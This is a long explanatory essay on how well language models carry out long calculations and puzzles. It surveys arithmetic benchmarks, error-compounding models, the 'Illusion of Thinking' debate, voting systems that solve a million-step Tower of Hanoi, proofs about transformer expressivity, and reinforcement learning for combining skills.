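The limit for multiplication has moved a long way since GPT-4's 4 percent on four-digit numbers. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reports that GPT-4o still struggled with four digits, while the reasoning model o1 began to struggle beyond nine. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes in an informal check with numbers of up to nine digits by sanand0, in *LLM Mental Math*. (The same check had recorded no correct answer to its nine-digit problem in May 2025, but its answer key had rounded the product, so that earlier score is worthless.)

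The latest figures come from Mohsenvand's October 31, 2026 comparison of his worksheet system with ten language models. Each model had up to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer. For seven of the models, the table shows how many problems out of 20 each solved exactly when both numbers had the given length.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits |
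|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

The first four models also made no mistakes on shorter products. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so stored answers can't explain these scores. Multiplying one pair by the schoolbook method takes 400 single-digit products and then a long addition. Familiar fragments could explain the scores only if the fragments were very small.

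These results also count against a newer claim that models have a fixed limit. Patil and colleagues asked seven models to add up many single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven managed 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30, regardless of model size. Patil and colleagues attribute this to the transformer design, but they tested older models not trained for long reasoning. The four best models in the table can evidently handle hundreds of digit products, perhaps by adding them up as they go.

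Accuracy still falls with length, but sometimes because a model runs out of tokens rather than because it gets a step wrong. Running out of tokens caused all 18 of GLM-5.3's failures on 20-digit products and 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures on 1,000-digit sums. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B finished all 15 of the 20-digit products it got wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also finished the sums they got wrong. Their answers differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits, and nothing in the form of the answers showed that they were wrong.

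Nobody outside the companies knows how much worked arithmetic these models saw in training, or how long the numbers were. So the scores can't show that the models extended a method to larger problems than they saw in training, which is the test GPT-3 failed. The scores do show that models that write out their steps aren't limited to four or five digits.

At least one recent model, Qwen3.5-397B, can also multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave it ten solved examples and had it answer immediately, and it got 90.6 percent of the products right. But it scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested operations.

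## Whether long chains fail from accumulated slips or a missing method

A model can get worse as calculations get longer either because it has a sound method but makes occasional slips that add up over many steps, or because it has no method that works beyond the lengths it was trained on. The memorization argument depends on the second explanation, since a model that only slips may still have a fully general method.

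### How small errors add up

Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that the model never corrects one. The chance of getting two steps right in a row is then p × p, and the chance of getting n right is

P(success) = pⁿ

To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

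n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 can complete about 69 steps before its chance of having made no errors falls to 50%. At 0.999, it can complete about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, therefore lets the model complete chains about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

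Under the same formula, a model's success rate can collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that a model would solve at two levels of step accuracy.

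| Disks | Moves | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 | 94 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 | 88 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003 | 36 |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time solves about half of the six-disk puzzles but almost none of the nine-disk ones, even though it chooses moves the same way in both.

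Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percent past a certain size. They assume that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so they take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But they also estimate the chance of solving Tower of Hanoi with N disks as p raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1, where p is the chance of getting each move right. This drops abruptly as disks are added, even for a model that follows the right algorithm and rarely slips.

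Other patterns would be better evidence that something besides slips causes the failures. Independent slips are scattered over the whole chain, so errors that recur at the same steps need another explanation if those steps look no harder than the rest. A model that only slips still writes a full-length answer, so slips don't explain why a model stops early. If step accuracy p is constant, the first mistake comes after about 1/(1 − p) steps on average, however long the puzzle is. If it comes sooner in longer puzzles, step accuracy falls as puzzles get longer.

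### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a collapse of this kind in reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary while the rules stayed the same:

- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colors and have to trade sides by sliding or jumping, never moving backward. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
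- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude and DeepSeek, and a program checked every move. Shojaee and colleagues also ran Claude without its long reasoning and compared DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. The ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better on small puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

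The models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but began to shorten near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. The models appear to stop reasoning early, which the compounding formula doesn't predict. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

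They also put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. They count this as a further weakness, since following a method should be easier than finding one. For Tower of Hanoi, though, the result is evidence against a missing method, because a model that lacked one should have improved when given one. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret, because the method in that prompt tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search.

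Slips at a constant rate don't fit the results either. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. A 94 percent success rate would require about 99.8 percent accuracy per move, which should have let it solve eight disks 60 percent of the time. It scored close to zero on eight disks, and the models' first mistake in that puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50. Accuracy per move must therefore have been lower in the larger puzzle.

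Comparing Tower of Hanoi with River Crossing supports the memorization argument better than the collapse does. Claude failed the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, which takes only 11 moves, after about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few solutions because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. But River Crossing also requires the solver to try moves and reject those that can't lead to a solution, while a simple rule determines every move in Tower of Hanoi.

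### Objections and re-tests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. Each move takes about ten tokens to write out, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the sizes above 12.

The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, because the 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop, and quotes an output that reads, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early may explain some failures and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but it wouldn't cause wrong moves before that point, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves long before the end.

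In the River Crossing test, the original study wrongly counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have removed those puzzles, but they point out that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also applied the compounding formula to single tokens. If each token is right 99.99 percent of the time, a 10,000-token answer is free of errors less than 37 percent of the time. In response, Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token instead of choosing partly at random. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18.2 percent with random choice. Random choice is therefore not the main cause of the failures, but slips could still be, since a model's most probable token can be wrong.

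Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they did very well, though the test included only a few trials. The models can evidently produce the method, but they may have memorized it, since this program is a standard exercise in programming courses.

Later tests without these faults still found failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position, to keep each answer short. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

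Gemini did much better on River Crossing once the researchers used only puzzles with a solution. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which can carry at most three pairs across, and it solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That solution takes nearly 200 crossings, but it repeats one simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, so no actor is ever away from their agent. Gemini struggled most with only five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

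Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position after each legal one, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, often by going in loops.

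Su and colleagues ran each model only once, so the exact sizes mean little, but looping doesn't look like random slips. In Tower of Hanoi the goal is reachable from every position, so a player who can see the disks can recover from any bad move. A player who keeps returning to the same positions either has no rule for choosing the next move or is copying earlier moves. Copying is a real possibility here because the prompt contained all the earlier moves.

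### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's own earlier answers affect its accuracy. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Every turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning and no stored facts. A step counted as correct if the model updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

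All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when answering without written steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per step, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake. Step accuracy fell as the task went on, a pattern the Tower of Hanoi results also imply.

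To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and relate it to models being trained to continue text, since the most likely continuation of a series full of mistakes may be another mistake.

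Increasing model size reduced the loss of accuracy over long tasks but not the loss caused by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history of earlier answers was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Long reasoning solved this problem in Qwen3, whose reasoning versions were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without long reasoning.

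In self-conditioning, the model can do each step, but the text it has already written makes it less likely to do so. This is different from both a random slip and a missing method. Long reasoning and a shorter history both help, so self-conditioning isn't an inherent limit of language models. Sinha and colleagues describe their results as observations about current models, not properties of transformers.

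They also measured how many of these additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80 percent success. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four, while its reasoning counterpart R1 did over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one slip in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to one in 540. These tasks are long but don't necessarily require a long chain of dependent steps, because a model can add the numbers in any order and combine partial sums.

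Newer models appear to slip even less often. In Mohsenvand's comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on thousand-digit sums implies about one slip per 20,000 columns.

### A million moves without a mistake

If a long history lowers step accuracy, a system could avoid the problem by not giving the model that history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They requested each move separately from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position.

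Ordinary software checked and combined the answers. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were wrong more often. It then asked for more answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has a single rival, and the required lead is k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

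The model's error rate on answers of normal length was about one in a thousand, so without voting, its chance of making a million correct moves would be practically zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole solution is about 0.1 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't quite true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system still solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

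Much of this success is due to the surrounding system. The software split up the task, passed on the position and counted the votes, and the researchers supplied the strategy, although it is the one language models propose most often. Meyerson and colleagues present their result as a test of carrying out insights, as distinct from having them. The result doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini could solve even a ten-disk puzzle alone.

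The result still shows that the model could apply the strategy in practically all of a million different positions, which a store of memorized solutions could hardly cover. Voting can only strengthen an answer that the model already favors, so if the model had lacked the right rule for some kinds of position, more votes would have made the wrong move more certain. The model's error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, so the falling accuracy in other experiments probably comes from how much the model has to write and keep track of.

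### Where voting fails

The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt, asked for one move per request, and used similar voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles with 11 checkers on each side but only 16 percent with 12.

The model was almost always right in most positions, but in a few it was wrong more than half the time, so further votes only confirmed the wrong move. In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, its error rate never rose above 8 percent in any position with up to 12 disks. Errors concentrated in a few positions aren't accumulated slips, and the difficulty of those positions alone doesn't explain them, because different models failed in largely different ones.

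Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini did better on the positions where it had performed worst when it wrote out eight moves instead of one. Their system, LEAD, uses these longer attempts whenever the first votes disagree, and combines attempts that began at neighboring positions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76 percent of the 195-move puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of the 323-move puzzles with 17 on each side.

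The model could often find the right move in these positions, but tended to miss it when it considered only the next move. This is closer to having a method that works unevenly than to lacking one. It also shows that a shorter history isn't always better, because a few correct recent moves can help a model as much as wrong ones can mislead it.

### Long calculations with and without code

Letting a model write and run a program is another way to separate the method from its execution. The Tower of Hanoi program was too familiar to be a good test, but *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) used randomly generated problems that no model is likely to have seen.

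In these problems, a hidden rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a list of terms, and each term flips the output if four particular positions in the row all contain a 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows with their outputs, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must work out how the known terms affect each row's output, undo those effects, and find which positions account for what is left. The prompt gives one of the new term's four positions, and a random guess at the other three has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

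The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two 2026 models. The scores with 15 known terms come from only ten attempts each.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 127 | 3 | 3 | 100 | 98 |
| 255 | 1 | 0 | 88 | 98 |

The 88 percent counts four server failures as wrong answers. Of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol completed, 44 out of 46 were correct.

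Koplow and colleagues describe the number of known terms as depth, but a model can work out the effects of those terms in any order, so more terms mainly mean more work. With 127 known terms and 32 rows, the model has to check 4,064 combinations of a term and a row. If it slipped once in about 1,200 checks, and any slip spoiled the answer, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time with 127 terms, 66 percent with 15, and no more often than by guessing with 255. Opus 4.8's results are close to these figures, though GPT-5.6 Sol did better with 15 terms. The simplest slip explanation therefore nearly fits, but the scores alone can't rule out that the models gave up on the larger problems and guessed.

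A follow-up experiment with two small reasoning versions of Qwen3 gives more direct evidence. After a model had solved a problem with 31 known terms by writing and running a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the prompt but no longer let the model run code. They then gave it new examples and asked for the next term. The models got less than 1 percent right, even with three chances to revise their answers. They had a working method but couldn't carry out its roughly one thousand checks without running the program.

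## What has been proved about transformers, and what written steps change

The experiments so far show what particular models do, but they can't show that every transformer must fail, because different training might have produced better weights. Theorists have proved that there are things no transformer of a given kind could compute, even with the best possible weights. Most of these proofs concern models that answer at once, and letting the model write out its steps removes most of the limits.

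### A fixed number of rounds

A transformer is a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32). In each layer, the network updates every position in the text at the same time, first by gathering information from the positions before it (attention) and then by transforming the result. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so a longer problem adds positions but not layers. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that this limits how many steps the network can do one after another before it writes a word.

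Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in places 2 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 5 and 3, then 3 and 1. A model that writes out its steps can record where the ball is after each swap: 5, 5, 3, 1. Each step requires only the ball's current place and the next swap, so the same small calculation works for a thousand swaps.

A model that answers at once can't go through the swaps one by one if there are more of them than layers. It could instead merge neighboring swaps. One layer computes that the first two swaps together move a ball from 2 to 5 and that the last two move a ball from 5 to 1. The next layer merges these results and finds that all four swaps move the ball from 2 to 1. Every layer halves the number of moves left, so 1,000 swaps take ten layers and a million take twenty.

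With this method, any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough sequence of swaps, but 32 layers would handle more than four billion. A limit that appears only for long enough inputs may therefore not affect the inputs people use.

### What TC0 is and what it excludes

Complexity theorists often describe the work a problem requires as a circuit of gates. Each gate takes ones and zeros as inputs and outputs a one or a zero. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

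Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer can't solve any problem outside TC0 if its number of layers stays fixed as the input length n grows, its internal numbers have at most on the order of log n bits of precision, and it writes no intermediate steps. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. Roughly, the result holds because attention is a weighted average over positions, and a fixed number of layers of majority gates can do the necessary arithmetic.

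Two of the aids in the two-hop experiments stay within this bound. Filler text adds positions but no layers. Looping adds rounds, but a fixed number of loops adds only a fixed number of rounds.

It is less certain what the bound excludes. In a larger class, NC1, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of n, though each gate can take only a few inputs. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tracking five shuffled cups is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer that meets the three conditions can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. Nobody has proved that they are different. (For four cups or fewer, a circuit with a fixed number of layers exists.)

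Yuan and colleagues mistakenly include multi-digit addition among the tasks that the bound rules out. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to ten or more and every column in between adds up to nine. A circuit can check all such pairs of columns at once, however long the numbers are. Multiplication is also in TC0, because a circuit can compute all the single-digit products at once and then use majority gates to add them in a fixed number of layers. The bound therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed at four-digit products or why newer models make mistakes in long sums.

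### One attention layer and two facts

A second limit, which also needs no unproved assumption, applies to a single attention layer. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) consider a prompt that lists the mothers of n people and the professions of n women, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother.

The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace only has to say that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so her message has to let Xavier look up any of the women.

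If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and distinguishing them all takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, at least two different lists produce the same message. Those lists give different professions for at least one woman, and if she is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

An attention layer faces the same problem. It has H heads, which are units that gather information in parallel. Each head adds up contributions from all positions, and the part that comes from the list of professions consists of d + 1 numbers of p bits each. The layer can't answer every such question correctly if

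n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

For random lists, the chance of a wrong answer is at least R / (3n log₂ n), where R is the left side of the inequality minus the right. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the right side is 66,048 bits. The limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the layer must get at least 17 percent of the answers wrong.

A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first layer can find Helen and the second can look her up. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't extend to several layers, though they suspect that models with several layers share the weakness. They also point out that, by the same reasoning, a single layer can't answer "where was Einstein born?" from a long list of birthplaces if the answer has to come from the last word's position. Real models do this easily, so the theorem is a poor guide to what a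 full network can do. The theorem also deals with facts given in the prompt, while the two-hop questions that models find hardest use facts stored in the weights.

### Limits that depend on unproved assumptions

Peng and colleagues use the fact that a computer needs little memory to work out the output of a transformer with any fixed number of layers. The working memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, because the computer can recalculate values instead of storing them. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with so little memory. NL is the class it could solve with the same memory if it could also make guesses and always guessed right. P is the class that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

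The table adds the cup problem to their results. In each row, a transformer that answers at once can't do the task on all large enough inputs unless the two classes are equal.

| Task | Unless |
|---|---|
| Track five shuffled cups | TC0 = NC1 |
| Decide whether allowed steps lead from a start to a goal | L = NL |
| Decide whether rules of the form "A or B" can all hold (2-SAT) | L = NL |
| Work out the output of any given circuit | L = P |
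| Decide whether rules such as "if A and B, then C" can all hold (Horn-SAT) | L = P |
| Solve equations in which 1 + 1 = 0 | L = Mod 2L, a class based on whether the number of successful guesses is odd |

Peng and colleagues believe that these results largely explain the failures that Dziri and colleagues found, since multiplication and the list problem both amount to evaluating a circuit. This part of their argument is weak because the theorem is about evaluating *any* circuit, and the circuits for multiplication are particularly easy ones. The list problem also requires little memory, because a solver who works from right to left has to remember only two totals at a time.

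Logic grid puzzles fit the explanation better. Peng and colleagues note that such puzzles are typically cases of satisfiability, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. If no fast method exists (P ≠ NP), large puzzles will be too hard for people and ordinary programs too, so the difficulty isn't specific to transformers. NP-completeness also doesn't explain failures on puzzles with only a few houses, which a simple program can solve by trying every arrangement.

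Such assumptions look less secure than they did a year ago. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard version of satisfiability takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson then lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and raised it to 96 after a November proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebra (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

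None of the results in the table relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have proved or refuted the assumptions they do rely on. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a collection of open problems, listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as open in August. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the November proof doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes. An October result, which Fortnow describes in *Open No More* (2026), proves that random choices add nothing to a computer with logarithmic memory. It is easy to confuse with L = NL, but NL concerns guesses that are always right. P ≠ NP was also still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

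### What written steps add

A model runs all its layers again for every token it writes. The number of passes through the layers therefore grows with the length of its output, and the TC0 bound no longer applies.

Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Its internal vectors have to grow slightly as the input gets longer, so that it can tell positions apart. The model works through the gates in an order that puts each one after the gates that feed into it. At each step, it looks up the values it needs among those already written, applies one gate, and writes the result, so no step needs many layers even if the circuit is deep.

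Which problems a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it can write. If the number of steps is proportional to the length of the input, it can do any task that, like the cups, requires keeping track of a fixed set of possible situations. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, it can solve every problem in P, but it still can't solve every logic puzzle unless P = NP.

Peng and colleagues also proved a lower limit on written steps, again for a single layer. To follow a long chain of links among n items, the layer has to write at least on the order of √(n / Hdp) steps. The chain in their proof is about that long, which means roughly that the layer can't skip many links. Long chains therefore require many written steps, but the result doesn't rule out following them.

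Yuan and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that networks compute smooth approximations while arithmetic has to be exact. They give a bound on the error after applying an operation k times in a row:

error after k applications ≤ Lᵏε

Here ε is the error of one application, and L (a number greater than 1, unrelated to the class L) measures how much the operation magnifies differences. This is only an upper bound, so it allows errors to grow exponentially but doesn't show that they do. Writing a step also interrupts any such growth. If the model gives 7 slightly less than full probability but writes 7, the next step starts from an exact 7. The model can still write the wrong digit, which is the kind of error the compounding formula describes.

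### Representing, learning and doing

The theorems concern what a transformer can represent, meaning what it could compute with some choice of weights. If no weights would let it do a task, training can't produce a model that does it. But when suitable weights exist, the theorems don't show whether training will find them, or whether a finished model will use what it has learned in a given conversation.

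Without an extra training signal, the two-layer network failed to learn multiplication, even though suitable weights existed. A deployed model can also fail at something it has learned, so a failure in use is weak evidence about what transformers can represent. A reliable success shows that suitable weights exist and that training found them.

A correct theorem about what transformers can represent may not matter in practice. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers can't recognize parity, for example whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. Peng and colleagues note that the limit appears only for unrealistically long inputs, and that other researchers have since found transformers that compute parity reliably for all practical purposes.

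Depth limits help explain why models that answered immediately did much better with parallel lookups than with lookups that depended on earlier results. But the theorems don't explain why models fail after three or four hops, since dozens of layers could in principle handle many more.

These proofs explain even less about the other failures. Adding in base 9 takes a circuit of the same depth as adding in base 10, so a limit on depth can't explain the gap in performance between them. The reversal curse depends on which links the network stores during training, and a network that can store the link from A to B can also store the one from B to A. The TC0 bound doesn't apply when models fail at the Tower of Hanoi despite having room to write out every move.

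## Whether training can teach models to combine skills

If models fail at long calculations because their training contained too few combinations of steps, then training on some combinations should help with others. In 2023, GPT-3 trained this way learned to multiply short numbers but still failed on longer ones. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what arithmetic GPT-3's original training data contained, so it's hard to tell what the extra training added.

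Newer experiments control for this. Researchers teach a model individual skills, train it on shallow combinations, such as one skill followed by another, and then test it on combinations that are deeper or have a different shape. Training on every combination is impractical. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 25 skills, there are 625 ordered pairs but about 244 million sequences of six.

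### Twenty-five invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". A model may already know how to do that, but it can't know that this is what func_16 does, so it can't solve the problems until the researchers teach it what the names mean.

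In the first stage, the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B the code of one function at a time and had it work out the outputs. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to memorize what each named function does. Training a model on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the prompts identified functions only by name, and some problems nested one function inside another. If a second function adds a string's mirror image, applying func_16 and then that function to "tihess" gives "tihessehit". Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group, and tested on combinations from the other. The model had learned every test function by itself but had never practiced combining any of them.

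The table gives the percentage of correct answers after different kinds of second-stage training.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | 2.6 at most |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised the model's score on combinations of four from 1 to about 15 percent. Training on single functions raised its score on those to about 90 percent but gave almost no improvement on longer combinations.

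The two training methods used the same pairs, so the difference must come from how they learn. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the right attempts, so it doesn't penalize mistakes. That is a plausible reason it failed here, though Yuan and colleagues didn't test it separately.

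On three-function problems, the versions of the model trained in other ways ignored the nesting in more than half of their answers, often by working out a single function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model no longer made this mistake. It got 28.1 percent of these problems right, and in another 55 percent it followed the nesting correctly but got one of the functions wrong.

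Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a new skill. This contradicts the view that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent. If that view were right, the untrained model should catch up when given many attempts. Instead, with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand.

These figures could also mean that the second stage restored an ability Llama already had. Llama had been trained on a great deal of computer code, which is full of nested functions, and the first stage may have suppressed that ability by training it only on problems with one function. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained their own transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew what its training data contained.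 As with Llama, reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results early and then stalled.

Some of the benefit also carried over to arithmetic. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. Yuan and colleagues taught a model the basic operations of both tasks but gave it reinforcement learning only on strings. On three-number puzzles, it scored 17 percent before that training, 20 percent after practice on single string functions, and 35 percent after practice that included pairs of functions. A model that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. With four numbers, the best model reached only about 6 percent. Familiarity can't easily explain the jump from 20 to 35 percent, since strings and sums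 share almost no content, but the model may have learned only a general habit of working through several steps.

### Longer problems and new shapes

In the string experiment, deeper problems were always longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown to separate length from structure. They replaced the numbers in each solution with letters, so that 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 = 16 has the pattern A × B × C + D. They also gave every pattern about the same share of the training data, because random generation produces some patterns more often than others. For example, there are 120 ways to generate A + B + C + D and only one to generate A ÷ (B − C ÷ D).

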